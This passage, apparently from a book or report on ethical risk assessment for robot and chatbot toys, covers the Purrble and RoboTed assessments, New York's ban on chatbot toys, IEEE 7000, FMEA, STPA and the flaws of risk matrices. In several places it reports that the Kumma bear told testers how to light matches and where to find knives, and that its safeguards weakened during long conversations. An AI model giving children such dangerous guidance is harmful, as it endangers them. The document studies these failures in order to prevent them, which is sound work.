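Winfield, van Maris and colleagues later expanded the RoboTed paper into a book chapter, *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. They repeated the table with the same thirteen hazards and levels, without adding harmful speech. They also assessed a real toy, which they believed was the first such assessment of a smart robot toy on the market.

The toy is Purrble, a small plush animal that helps children calm down. It vibrates with a fast heartbeat, as if it were anxious, and the heartbeat slows as the child strokes it. It works by a simple counter. A touch on the back might add one point, and turning the toy upside down takes away twenty. Purrble growls and chirps but has no language, camera, internet connection or stored data. Harmful speech and hacking are therefore impossible, and the assessment lists no risks in its privacy and security group.

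The psychological group, however, contained several hazards. A child who depends on Purrble could become more anxious when the battery runs out or a sister is using it. Parents might use the toy as a quick fix without addressing the cause of the distress. At school, owning one could mark a child out as having mental health problems and lead to bullying. Winfield and colleagues point out that several of these effects are indirect. Unlike RoboTed's psychological hazards, which follow from what the bear does, some of Purrble's follow from how other people react to the child who has it. They doubt that a team using BS 8611 alone would easily have found these hazards, and they credit their own range of backgrounds, which included psychology, ethics and social robotics.

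Two of the eleven had also published the research behind the toy's design. They knew Purrble very well, which is useful for finding hazards, but an outsider might have rated those hazards more harshly. None of the twelve is rated a plain "high".

The chapter also leaves open whether a company that applied all the measures could still earn a reasonable return, since the toy might become harder to sell. The risk of losing sales is a real obstacle for chatbot toys. Kumma's default greeting introduced it as "your best AI friend", and a designer who wanted to remove that line would have to persuade the people who market the bear.

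McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, tried the BS 8611 method on a working machine in the radiology department of a European hospital. They combined it with an ethics canvas, a worksheet that McGinn (2020), in *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas*, traces to a business planning tool. Using the canvas first, the team identified 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the people concerned, 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the hospital's service, and eight measures in response. They then used the BS 8611 method to identify nine risks they considered highly likely, and eight further measures.

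McGinn and colleagues found the two methods complementary. The canvas works from the bottom up, using people's views about a particular place, while the standard brings in a broader list from outside. The second set of measures supports this finding, since the team had already considered some sixty effects and still found eight more things to do. The counts don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, because whichever came second would have had less left to find. They also don't show how well any of the sixteen measures worked in the hospital. But the study is a good reason for a toymaker not to rely on the standard's list alone, even for a machine that never speaks to a child.

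### The New York ban

On 24 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans chatbot toys in New York for five years. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that she warned parents about toys that were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026) also links the ban to worries about the conversations children were having with their toys. The governor's first concern was therefore the hazard missing from RoboTed's table.

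Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* also lists risks to children's privacy and emotional health among lawmakers' reasons. Winfield and Winkle had covered both. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) had raised all three concerns in a letter the previous December, complaining of inappropriate content, privacy risks and manipulative ways of keeping children engaged.

The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. It bans making, distributing or selling one in the state, with a penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The attorney general does not have to prove that a toy has injured anyone. This resembles the ISO 12100 rule that a designer should assume a hazard will eventually lead to harm. The ban takes effect 90 days after the bill becomes law, so it will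 not be in force by Christmas 2026.

Legislators chose to remove the chatbot, just as Winfield and Winkle removed the child minder. The RoboTed assessment did not include this option, although a bear could sing and tell recorded stories without a chatbot. Purrble would probably remain legal because it cannot talk.

The New York State Senate's first printed draft of the bill called for a study by several state agencies, but the amended text does not. When the ban expires, lawmakers will have to decide whether chatbot toys have become safe enough, and the law does not require anyone to gather evidence before then.

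### Signs of a poor assessment

One way to judge the quality of an assessment from the finished document alone is to check the product description for functions with no hazard listed against them. RoboTed has motorised limbs and responds to hugs, yet the only physical hazards listed are a trip and a battery fire, not a pinched finger or caught hair. Perhaps Winfield and Winkle assumed that ordinary toy safety rules would cover these, but they do not say so. The Purrble assessment is clearer. It explains that it leaves out common hazards such as choking because the manufacturer, when asked about them, said the toy had safety certificates.

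Measures that nobody has checked are another bad sign. BS 8611 suggests ways to verify each remedy, but the RoboTed table has no column for verification. That is understandable because RoboTed is hypothetical, but the omission would be serious for a real toy. Miko's maker could have written "daily time limit" beside addiction and assumed the risk was dealt with. Murray and colleagues found the fault in the limit by setting it and waiting to see whether it worked.

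Ratings can also be too vague to act on. Eight of RoboTed's thirteen hazards are rated medium, so a battery fire ranks level with unsustainable fur. Three-level scales often have this weakness. In the Purrble table, the risk that the toy disturbs family relationships is rated "L/M/H", which covers the entire scale, and no measure is listed because the assessors thought the subject needed its own study. They were probably right, but "not yet assessed" would have been a clearer entry.

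Sometimes assessors consider the wrong users. Common Sense Media found cuddly AI toys that were labelled for ages 13 and over but advertised with children between 3 and 8. A company that assessed such a toy for teenagers would reach reassuring conclusions about attachment and bad language, but these would be of little use in judging the risks to a four-year-old. The assessment should start from the children shown in the advertisements. According to Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, Common Sense Media also advises parents to keep AI toys away from children under five altogether.

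Finally, the document may describe a product that the company no longer sells. This happens easily with chatbot toys, because the maker can replace the model without changing the rest of the toy. Kumma's owners could even switch models themselves on a website. The bear gave its detailed instructions for lighting a match when running on a model from the French company Mistral, so an assessment of Kumma in its default setting would have missed them. FoloToy could have tested every available model, or offered only the one it had tested.

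## Finding hazards that a checklist misses: stakeholder values and system analysis

Winfield and Winkle started from a good checklist when they assessed RoboTed but still missed harmful speech. A longer list might have included it, but eventually a new product will have a hazard that isn't on any list.

A team can also look for hazards without a checklist. It can ask people affected by the product what they value, and then how the product could damage it. IEEE 7000-2021, which ISO and IEC have adopted as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, uses this approach. Or the team can use a safety engineering technique that maps who or what controls the product's behaviour and then examines how that control could fail.

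### Starting from what people value

Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000, and she calls its method value-based engineering. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that a company has to meet several conditions before it starts, including support from top management and enough time for the work. It also needs a "value lead" who knows enough about both ethics and engineering to guide the discussion. The value lead does not take over the team's responsibility for ethics. *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, a draft chapter of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, proposed a similar post, a chief values officer, with the same warning.

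The search for hazards begins where people will use the product. Students in Vienna analysed an indoor tracking system that a fashion retailer wanted to offer to older customers. One group first read a list of ethical principles and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. A second group, which didn't read the list, went to the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists "prime" the people who read them. They may be right, but only the second group visited the shop, and the visit alone could explain the result.

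Next, the team puts three questions to a broad group of stakeholders, each drawn from a different ethical theory. For a robot teddy bear, the answers might look like this:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. What would get better or worse, and for whom, if a great many families had the bear? Children would hear more stories, and one company would hold recordings from a hundred thousand bedrooms.
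- Virtue ethics is about character. What would years with the bear do to the people around it? A child whose bear always agrees with her may get less practice at taking turns.
- Duty ethics is about principles that people should follow whatever the consequences. Which principles do the team members want society to keep, and does the bear affect them? One might be that nobody listens to a child without her parents' knowledge.

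Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

These questions can reveal issues that the usual principles do not cover. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants answered a user who said "I am so sad" in 2017. Amazon's Alexa replied, "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", and its Russian counterpart from Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event". The first reply conveys comfort and the second toughness, though neither invades anyone's privacy or discriminates against anyone. A child who grows up with either assistant will hear many replies of the same kind. The designers of a teddy bear also have to choose between such replies, whether or not they notice it.

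The team then groups the answers under core values, which are things people want for their own sake, such as privacy. Each core value has "value qualities", the particular forms it takes with this product. For privacy, these might be that the bear makes no secret recordings and the company sells no transcripts. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the team adds missing ones from law and philosophy.

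Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria, including whether the product is good for society, whether the company is using people merely as a means to an end, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing ethical guidelines, so lists come back into use at this stage. In the fashion shop, privacy might move back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law. Spiekermann and Winkler insist that the method does not trade values off against each other. A team with a fixed budget may find it hard to tell the ranking from a trade-off, because developers later use it to decide what to work on first.

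### From a value to a test

An "ethical value requirement" connects a value to the engineering. Spiekermann and Winkler give an example for informed consent, which is one quality of privacy: users must be able to consent easily, with information that they can find instantly and understand as laypeople. The team records each requirement in a value register and makes it as concrete as it can, preferably with a threshold that somebody can test. A toymaker could take privacy all the way through like this:

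| Stage | Entry for the teddy bear |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Parents can consent easily, with information they can find at once and understand without legal training |
| Threshold | After setting up the bear, nine out of ten parents can say what it records, who keeps the recordings and for how long |
| Ways to fail | A grandparent sets up the bear; an update sends the recordings to a different company |
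| System requirements | The microphone stays off until a parent has consented, and goes off again if the recipient of the data changes |

In the fifth row, the team assesses risk by looking for whatever could stop the product from meeting the requirement, and designs against it. The more serious the possible failure, the more thorough this search should be.

Some requirements need no engineering. Even an excellent help button in the fashion retailer's app would be useless if the shop had too few assistants to answer the calls. The toymaker has to decide whether it wants parents to understand its data policy before anyone can write the policy clearly.

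### What value-based engineering has found, and what it costs

The method produces a lot of material. Spiekermann and Winkler report that across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students of innovation management identified 54 ways the platform could harm a value and 63 values it could promote. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) describes the start-up as a real company and one of four case studies that tested the method.

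In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had participants plan three products: a bike courier app, a telemedicine system and a smart teddy bear. The participants, who were students according to Bednar's dissertation, used both the three ethical theories and product roadmapping, in which a company plans the features it will add over time. The theories produced more than three times as many ideas about values than roadmapping did. These ideas were also more original and covered possible harms to a wider range of people.

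This is encouraging, but roadmapping is a weak comparison because nobody designed it to find ethical problems. A toymaker would learn more from a comparison with a good checklist such as the one in BS 8611. The number of ideas is also a rough measure of success, since a list of fifty-four harms can still omit the one that later injures a child.

BMW and UNICEF have also tested the standard successfully, according to WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes using it for education technology. Most of this evidence comes from people who developed, teach or publish the method, so an independent trial would be more useful than another report of success.

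Following IEEE 7000 takes much more than hours in workshops. According to the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), a company needs suppliers who will give it appropriate access to their systems, and many will not. The company may then have to drop a supplier it likes or build the component itself. Values also influence which features the developers work on, and when. A small toymaker that rents its chatbot would find these conditions hard to meet because it cannot build a large language model. If no developer gives it enough access, it has to drop the chatbot or stop claiming to follow the standard.

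A value register helps a toymaker identify what to protect, but it is less helpful for working out how an ordinary conversation about dragons could lead a child to look for matches. Safety engineers have better tools for that.

### FMEA: how each part could fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s, and engineers have since applied it to space shuttles and nuclear power plants. A team lists every function of a product, or every step of a process, and asks how each could fail. For each failure, the team records its effect, its cause and how someone would notice it, then scores the failures to decide which to deal with first.

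One function of a chatbot toy would be to block unsuitable replies. The filter could block nothing, block only some of what it should, or block too much, such as a child's sensible question about her own body. It could also do something its designers never intended, such as cutting one word and reversing the meaning of a sentence. The team would then check the microphone, the speech recognition and the deletion of recordings in the same way. The method is thorough, and people who know the product can use it without much training.

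FMEA works best when harm follows from something that breaks. When Kumma told its testers where to find knives, its microphone, speaker and chatbot were all working, and the answer may well have been correct. A careful team could still catch this hazard by defining the toy's function as "answer in a way that suits a small child", but the team would need to have thought of most of the problem already to define it that way.

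### STPA: how control could fail

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of a whole system, one that depends on how machines, people and organisations act on each other. In her account, an accident happens when nothing in the system controls a dangerous situation, even if every part works. Leveson and John Thomas developed this idea into a method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which has four steps.

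Suppose a toymaker builds a bear like RoboTed, rents the chatbot's language model from a large developer and adds its own filter.

**Losses.** The team starts with what its stakeholders would find unacceptable:

- a child gets hurt
- a child hears something frightening or sexual
- a family loses control of its recordings

The team then describes hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the bear is telling a child something unsuitable for her age. The team turns this into a constraint that the bear must not tell a child anything unsuitable for her age. It also draws a boundary around what it can influence. The toymaker chooses the model, the instructions, the filter and the parents' app, but it can't influence how the developer trained the model or where a family keeps its matches.

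**Control structure.** Next, the team maps who or what controls what, and how each controller finds out what happened. Engineers draw this as a diagram, with control running down the page and feedback running up. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | What it controls | How | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model | Training, safeguards, updates | Usage data, complaints from toymakers |
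| Toymaker | The chatbot and the filter | Choice of model, instructions, settings | Its own tests, complaints from parents |
| Chatbot | The conversation | Answering or changing the subject | The child's words |
| Filter | What the bear says aloud | Blocking a reply | The text of that reply |
| Parent | The bear | Switching it off, setting limits | The app, and whatever the child mentions |

The last column is often the most revealing. The chatbot receives the child's words but may not identify the speaker as a child. If the app shows no transcripts, her parents have to rely on what the five-year-old chooses to tell them about the conversations.

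**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action in turn and asks when it would be dangerous. STPA supplies four prompts. For the chatbot's action of answering a child, they could lead to these entries:

- Acting does harm. The child asks how dragons make fire, and the chatbot explains how to strike a match.
- Failing to act does harm. The child says she has swallowed a battery, and the chatbot does not tell her to fetch an adult.
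- The timing is wrong. The bear speaks the reply before the filter has checked it.
- The action goes on too long or stops too soon. The conversation continues for an hour, and the model's safeguards weaken, as Kumma's did.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why each of these things would happen. For the lesson on matches there are several plausible explanations:

- The chatbot has no information about the speaker's age and answers as it would answer an adult.
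- The filter looks for swearing and sex, and "match" is neither.
- The toymaker relies on the developer's safeguards, while the developer expects the toymaker to adapt the model for children.
- The developer has replaced the model since the toymaker tested it.
- Parents see no transcripts, so the bear gives the same answer in other homes for months before anybody complains.

In each scenario, every machine could be working as designed. The harm comes from how the parts fit together, so a test of the language model alone could miss it. The scenarios also lead directly to requirements. The second-to-last, for example, suggests that the developer should announce every model change and that the toymaker should then repeat its tests.

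So STPA can identify harmful speech as a hazard without starting from a list of hazards. But the result depends on which losses the team names at the start. If the team had written only "a child gets hurt", the analysis would have led to matches and knives but probably not to sexual talk, because sexual talk would not have counted as a loss. It is also easier to find a hazard after newspapers have reported it, so better evidence has to come from people who tried these methods without knowing the hazard in advance.

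### What practitioners thought of the methods

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and spent about five minutes introducing each method and then about ten discussing it.

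The participants agreed that both methods would bring some order to work they described as improvised. They noticed that FMEA has no step for considering society or how people use a system. STPA appealed to many of them because it starts with stakeholders and losses, but one ethicist warned that its diagrams replace social life with simplified stand-ins. Several wondered how either method would apply to a model with no fixed use. They also doubted that their employers would adopt the methods, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

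These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and five minutes is very little time to understand STPA. The interviews are better evidence about the companies than about STPA. Even a good method will be hard to adopt if it takes time and managers judge teams by how soon they launch.

### Trials on machine-learning systems

The following year, the group tried both methods itself on programs that generate an image from a written description (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such programs. Then they applied each method, without adapting it to ethics, to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and using the finished program to plan a film.

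| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining model and filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Each method therefore produced 47 entries, many with social consequences. The researchers counted such consequences for 12 of the 22 failure modes in the first row. Using both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, and the program might then fail to recognise words that artists from those groups use. Rismani and colleagues had not seen anyone discuss this problem before.

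STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late to be useful. No part of the software has failed in that case, so an analyst who looked only at the software would miss the problem.

The equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. The researchers left out some control actions and some steps of the film-maker's work, and described the exercise as a proof of concept. The same people did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. They checked the results against published research, which can confirm a known hazard but cannot settle whether a new one is real.

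Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later adapted STPA for AI in *From Silos to Systems*. They worked through three cases: a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image generators again. Their version, PHASE, adds social harms to the losses a team should consider, such as a patient's loss of privacy or of control over daily life. It also allows for a component's role to change. The sepsis program advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its advice, the program controls them. Similarly, a teddy bear that begs a child to stay has begun to control the child.

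PHASE also covers systems whose abilities change after release, because an update or a new use can make the existing safeguards inadequate. Traditional STPA covers such changes less, since aircraft do not usually gain new abilities suddenly.

The sepsis case shows most clearly why an analyst looking for hazards has to examine the data, the program and the doctor as one system. Even if an audit finds that the program's predictions are accurate enough, a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misunderstood a correct one.

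### Handing the lists to a language model

Analyses like these take time. In the image-generator trial, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage. Six such applications would take 60 to 72 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work, not counting the workshops and interviews. For the insulin case, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

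Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, suggest leaving much of the listing to a language model. They tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which few people would consider dangerous. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help and under human supervision. Working through all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost under two dollars.

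Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not have thought of the chatbot sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions. Other entries were minor or far-fetched. The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Those three did not include sending hikers out in dangerous conditions. This was only a demonstration, but it shows that when a model can list many hazards quickly, the work left for people is deciding which ones to address.

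Hong and colleagues describe a single example and do not compare its results with an expert's, so their study cannot show what the model missed. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. The main danger, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers may hand over the whole analysis and stop thinking, and a better model would not remove it. For example, a toymaker that receives a tidy table of 50 hazards may think it has finished, even though nobody in the company has talked to a child.

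### Mapping a welfare algorithm with outsiders

Most of these analyses relied on researchers and developers. In the Netherlands, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) involved people outside these groups in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. The researchers studied Avola, a program that applies welfare law to a person's data and advises caseworkers on whether that person qualifies for benefits. The city that uses Avola lists it in a public register of algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know what the register leaves out.

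Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for civil-society organisations, and two for municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. Six of them attended one of two mapping workshops, each three hours long. Each participant received a large printed map of the system, based mostly on the register, and added whatever was missing. The researchers combined the six maps and carried out an STPA on the result.

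The participants knew different things. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. Civil-society staff added other ways to complain, including the courts and the data protection authority. They also questioned the register's statement that a caseworker always makes the final decision, because a caseworker who disagrees with Avola may be short of time and may have to justify the disagreement. A member of the ombudsman's staff pointed out that a resident's data could be out of date.

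Together, these contributions describe a believable accident. Old data leads Avola to the wrong result. The caseworker accepts it because the program seems only to apply the law, and an eligible person gets no money. That person may complain, but the city does not track Avola's error rates, so nobody notices if it is happening to others. In its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the city describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

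De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. That seems right, but the outside participants were only part of the reason the hazards came to light, because the researchers had also obtained the city's internal rights assessment. None of the participants received welfare or worked as a caseworker. The researchers chose ombudsmen and civil-society staff because they already act on residents' behalf and know how to contest a decision. That is a sensible reason to include them, but it is a weaker reason to leave out residents on welfare, who would know what it is like to wait for the money.

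The ombudsman's staff had reservations about the method. They added the least to the maps, and one saw the meeting between resident and caseworker as "the only human connection" in them. A diagram can show that a complaint reaches the wrong office but not why a frightened person might never complain.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

STPA looks for ways that the losses a team has listed could happen, so whoever writes the list strongly influences the result. A team can be tempted to list the company's own losses. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), which proposes checking the ethics of AI with methods from safety engineering, gives fairness, assets and reputation as examples of what a stakeholder might lose. The insulin case included a loss of money, and the sepsis case included a loss of reputation for the doctor. These losses are real, but they raise the same problem as ISO 31000, because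 a company can protect its own objectives without protecting a child.

Rismani and colleagues reply that no method can force an analyst to be complete, but that STPA at least makes the team write down its losses first, so others can see what is missing and object. This is a good reply if others can see the document, but in the Dutch city they could not. The register recorded that the city had carried out its rights assessment, but not what the assessment had found.

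Two analysts may draw the same system differently and find different hazards, so Rismani and colleagues also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. They provide templates and a worked example, which they tried out with graduate students. These should help beginners complete the steps, but probably won't give them the experience to notice that an important controller is missing from the diagram.

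Inviting outsiders before the team settles its list of losses would help with both problems. De Troya and colleagues asked their participants to concentrate on the map, the second step, and did the rest of the analysis themselves. The artists in the image-generator trial came in earlier, and what they valued about their work shaped the list of losses. A toymaker could start this way with parents, a nursery teacher and a children's nurse. It could also watch children play with an early version of the bear that has no microphone. Although the children will not name losses, they will do things with the bear that no adult in the room had imagined.

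STPA and FMEA cannot settle whether anyone should build a system. In their interview study, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that guesses a person's gender, which either method could make slightly safer. IEEE 7000 does somewhat better, because its ranking begins with whether the product is good for society, but it still relies on the company to act on a negative answer.

### Choosing a method

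The methods suit different stages of a project. Asking about values is most useful before a design exists, when the team can still change the product's purpose or abandon the product. STPA needs a rough design, because the team has to know who will control what. FMEA needs more detail, because it examines functions or steps one at a time. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA before FMEA, because it is usually harder to change how a system works than to replace one of its parts.

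Not every toy needs all of these methods. The makers of Purrble, which cannot talk or go online, could learn most of what they need from a checklist, an FMEA of its few functions, and conversations with families about how a child might come to depend on it. STPA takes days, but it is worth doing for a chatbot toy, because the developer, the toymaker and the parents each control part of what the toy does and none of them sees all of it.

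The checklist is still useful, but it may be better to use it last, because lists influence what readers look for. A team that has already talked to families and drawn its diagram can go through BS 8611 row by row to look for anything it has missed.

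## Rating likelihood and severity

After talking to families, drawing its diagrams and going through the checklist, a team may have fifty hazards and only enough time to deal with ten. It therefore rates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and starts with the hazards that rate highest. If the scoring scheme is poor, the team can spend its time on lower-risk hazards and miss more serious ones.

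### How safety engineers score risk

The most common tool is the risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood band and a severity band into one risk level. This small example uses invented bands, with likelihood running from 0 to 1 and severity from 0 to 100.

| Likelihood | Severity under 10 | Severity 10 to 40 | Severity over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.5 | Medium | High | High |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Low | Medium | High |
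| Under 0.1 | Low | Low | Medium |

Larger versions work the same way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes one with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, which combine to give a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same aspect of a system, the assessor keeps the highest level, because an average could hide one serious scenario among several mild ones.

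Carmakers use a different scheme, from ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as brakes that engage by themselves on a motorway. They rate how badly people would be hurt (S1 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D. Level D brings the strictest requirements and applies only when all three ratings are the worst possible.

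The carmakers' ratings leave out how often the malfunction happens. Engineers assume that it will happen and use the level to decide how much effort to put into preventing it. A toymaker that doesn't know how often the chatbot in its robot teddy bear will misbehave could do the same. It would assume that the bear says something harmful, then ask how much damage that could do, how often a child is alone with the bear, and whether anyone could step in, given that a five-year-old in her bedroom has very little control over the situation.

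In FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores and addresses the failures with the largest products first. At least one AI company has adopted a similar method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to give each hazard a score between 1 and 64.

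### How the scores mislead

Suppose the toymaker uses the matrix above to rate two harms, again with invented numbers. The first is that a child cries when the bear's battery runs out, with a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 12. The second is that she stops telling her parents when something is wrong and tells the bear instead, with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 35. Under the matrix, the first is a high risk and the second is a medium one, even though the expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity) is 6.6 for the first and 15.75 for the second.

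The mistake arises because likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.45 fall in different bands, while severities of 12 and 35 fall in the same one. The middle cell of the table covers expected harms from 1 (0.1 × 10) to 20 (0.5 × 40), and the team would treat them all alike.

Official matrices have the same problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses about 52 pounds of fuel a week, five times as much as the second.

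Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices in general are prone to such errors. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If the more likely harms tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate.

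A small example shows how that last result can happen. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each into two bands at 0.5. A harm that is low on both is a low risk, and a harm that is high on only one is a medium risk. Now suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every harm on the list. A harm with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates low, and its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A harm with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates medium, but its expected harm is only 0.09. The matrix ranks every such pair of low and medium risks in the wrong order, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as they get closer together. It therefore does worse on these pairs than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

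This pattern is common in practice, since nuisances happen more often than disasters. Even when likelihood and severity are unrelated, a matrix can misrank risks, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. This criticism assumes that expected harm is the correct measure. A team that gives extra weight to grave harms, as many people would, may accept some of the reversed rankings.

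FMEA's product can misrank risks even without bands. Suppose the team scores the bear pestering children about paid features at 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection, and a battery fire at 10, 2 and 3. The pestering comes to 80 and the fire to 60, so a moderate harm ranks above the worst one on the list. Multiplying also treats the scores as real quantities, although nobody has shown that a harm scored 8 is twice as bad as one scored 4. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

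### What ethics guidance uses instead

Winfield and Winkle used a much simpler method when they followed BS 8611 to assess RoboTed. They gave each hazard a single level, described as its likelihood, and did not rate severity separately. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a hazard rated "medium" is likely but minor or unlikely but severe.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding guide to assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, divides severity into three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is for the people it affects. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how far they could get back to where they were before, and with how much effort. Probability is the fourth variable. For two of the bear's hazards, a team might write:

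| Variable | A thief copies the child's recordings | A child talks to the bear instead of making friends |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Distressing, and serious if the thief can find her | Slight on any one day, serious if it lasts for years |
| Scope | Every family whose recordings the company keeps, all at once | Perhaps a small share of owners, over a long period |
| Reversibility | Very low, since nobody can recall the copies | Good at first, worse the longer it goes on |
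| Probability | Depends on the company's security | Unknown without a study that follows the children |

Including reversibility is an improvement, because ordinary matrices leave it out. The Council of Europe also wants assessors to ask who would suffer a given harm most acutely. But its guide doesn't specify how to combine the four variables. A team may use a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, and the guide suggests only that the method take account of both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. Two teams could therefore agree on every entry in the table and still rank the hazards differently.

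IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from 2020, relies on measuring people's well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who served on the group that wrote it, describe the process in *IEEE 7010*. A team using the practice first sets out what the system is for and whom it could affect, and interviews those people. It then chooses indicators of well-being, preferably from established surveys, across twelve domains that include health, work, community and satisfaction with life. It collects data before and after people start using the system, both from users and from similar people who do not use it. Finally, it uses the results to improve the system and the next round of measurement.

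For Joan, the pensioner with the care robot, an assessor might count the days each week she sees somebody and give her a short loneliness questionnaire. The assessor would do this before the robot arrived and again six and twelve months later, and do the same with nearby pensioners without a robot. If both groups saw fewer people, the cause might be a hard winter, but if only the robot owners did, the robot would be a more likely cause.

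This would produce better evidence about Joan than any of the scoring schemes could, but it would arrive late, since most of the data comes from people who already live with the product. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to trace a change in well-being to one product, and that the data can be highly sensitive. In 2020 they offered only hypothetical examples. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* has since set out to turn this work into methods, metrics and tools.

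### What makes ethical harms hard to score

Robot designers rarely have figures for how often harm occurs, even for physical injuries, whereas a battery maker can test a thousand batteries and count the fires. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) found it surprisingly difficult to get accident statistics for the world's 2.4 million industrial robots. A search of the US workplace regulator's records back to 1984 returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal, while another American agency had counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot in a shopping mall had bruised a child's leg only because a newspaper reported it.

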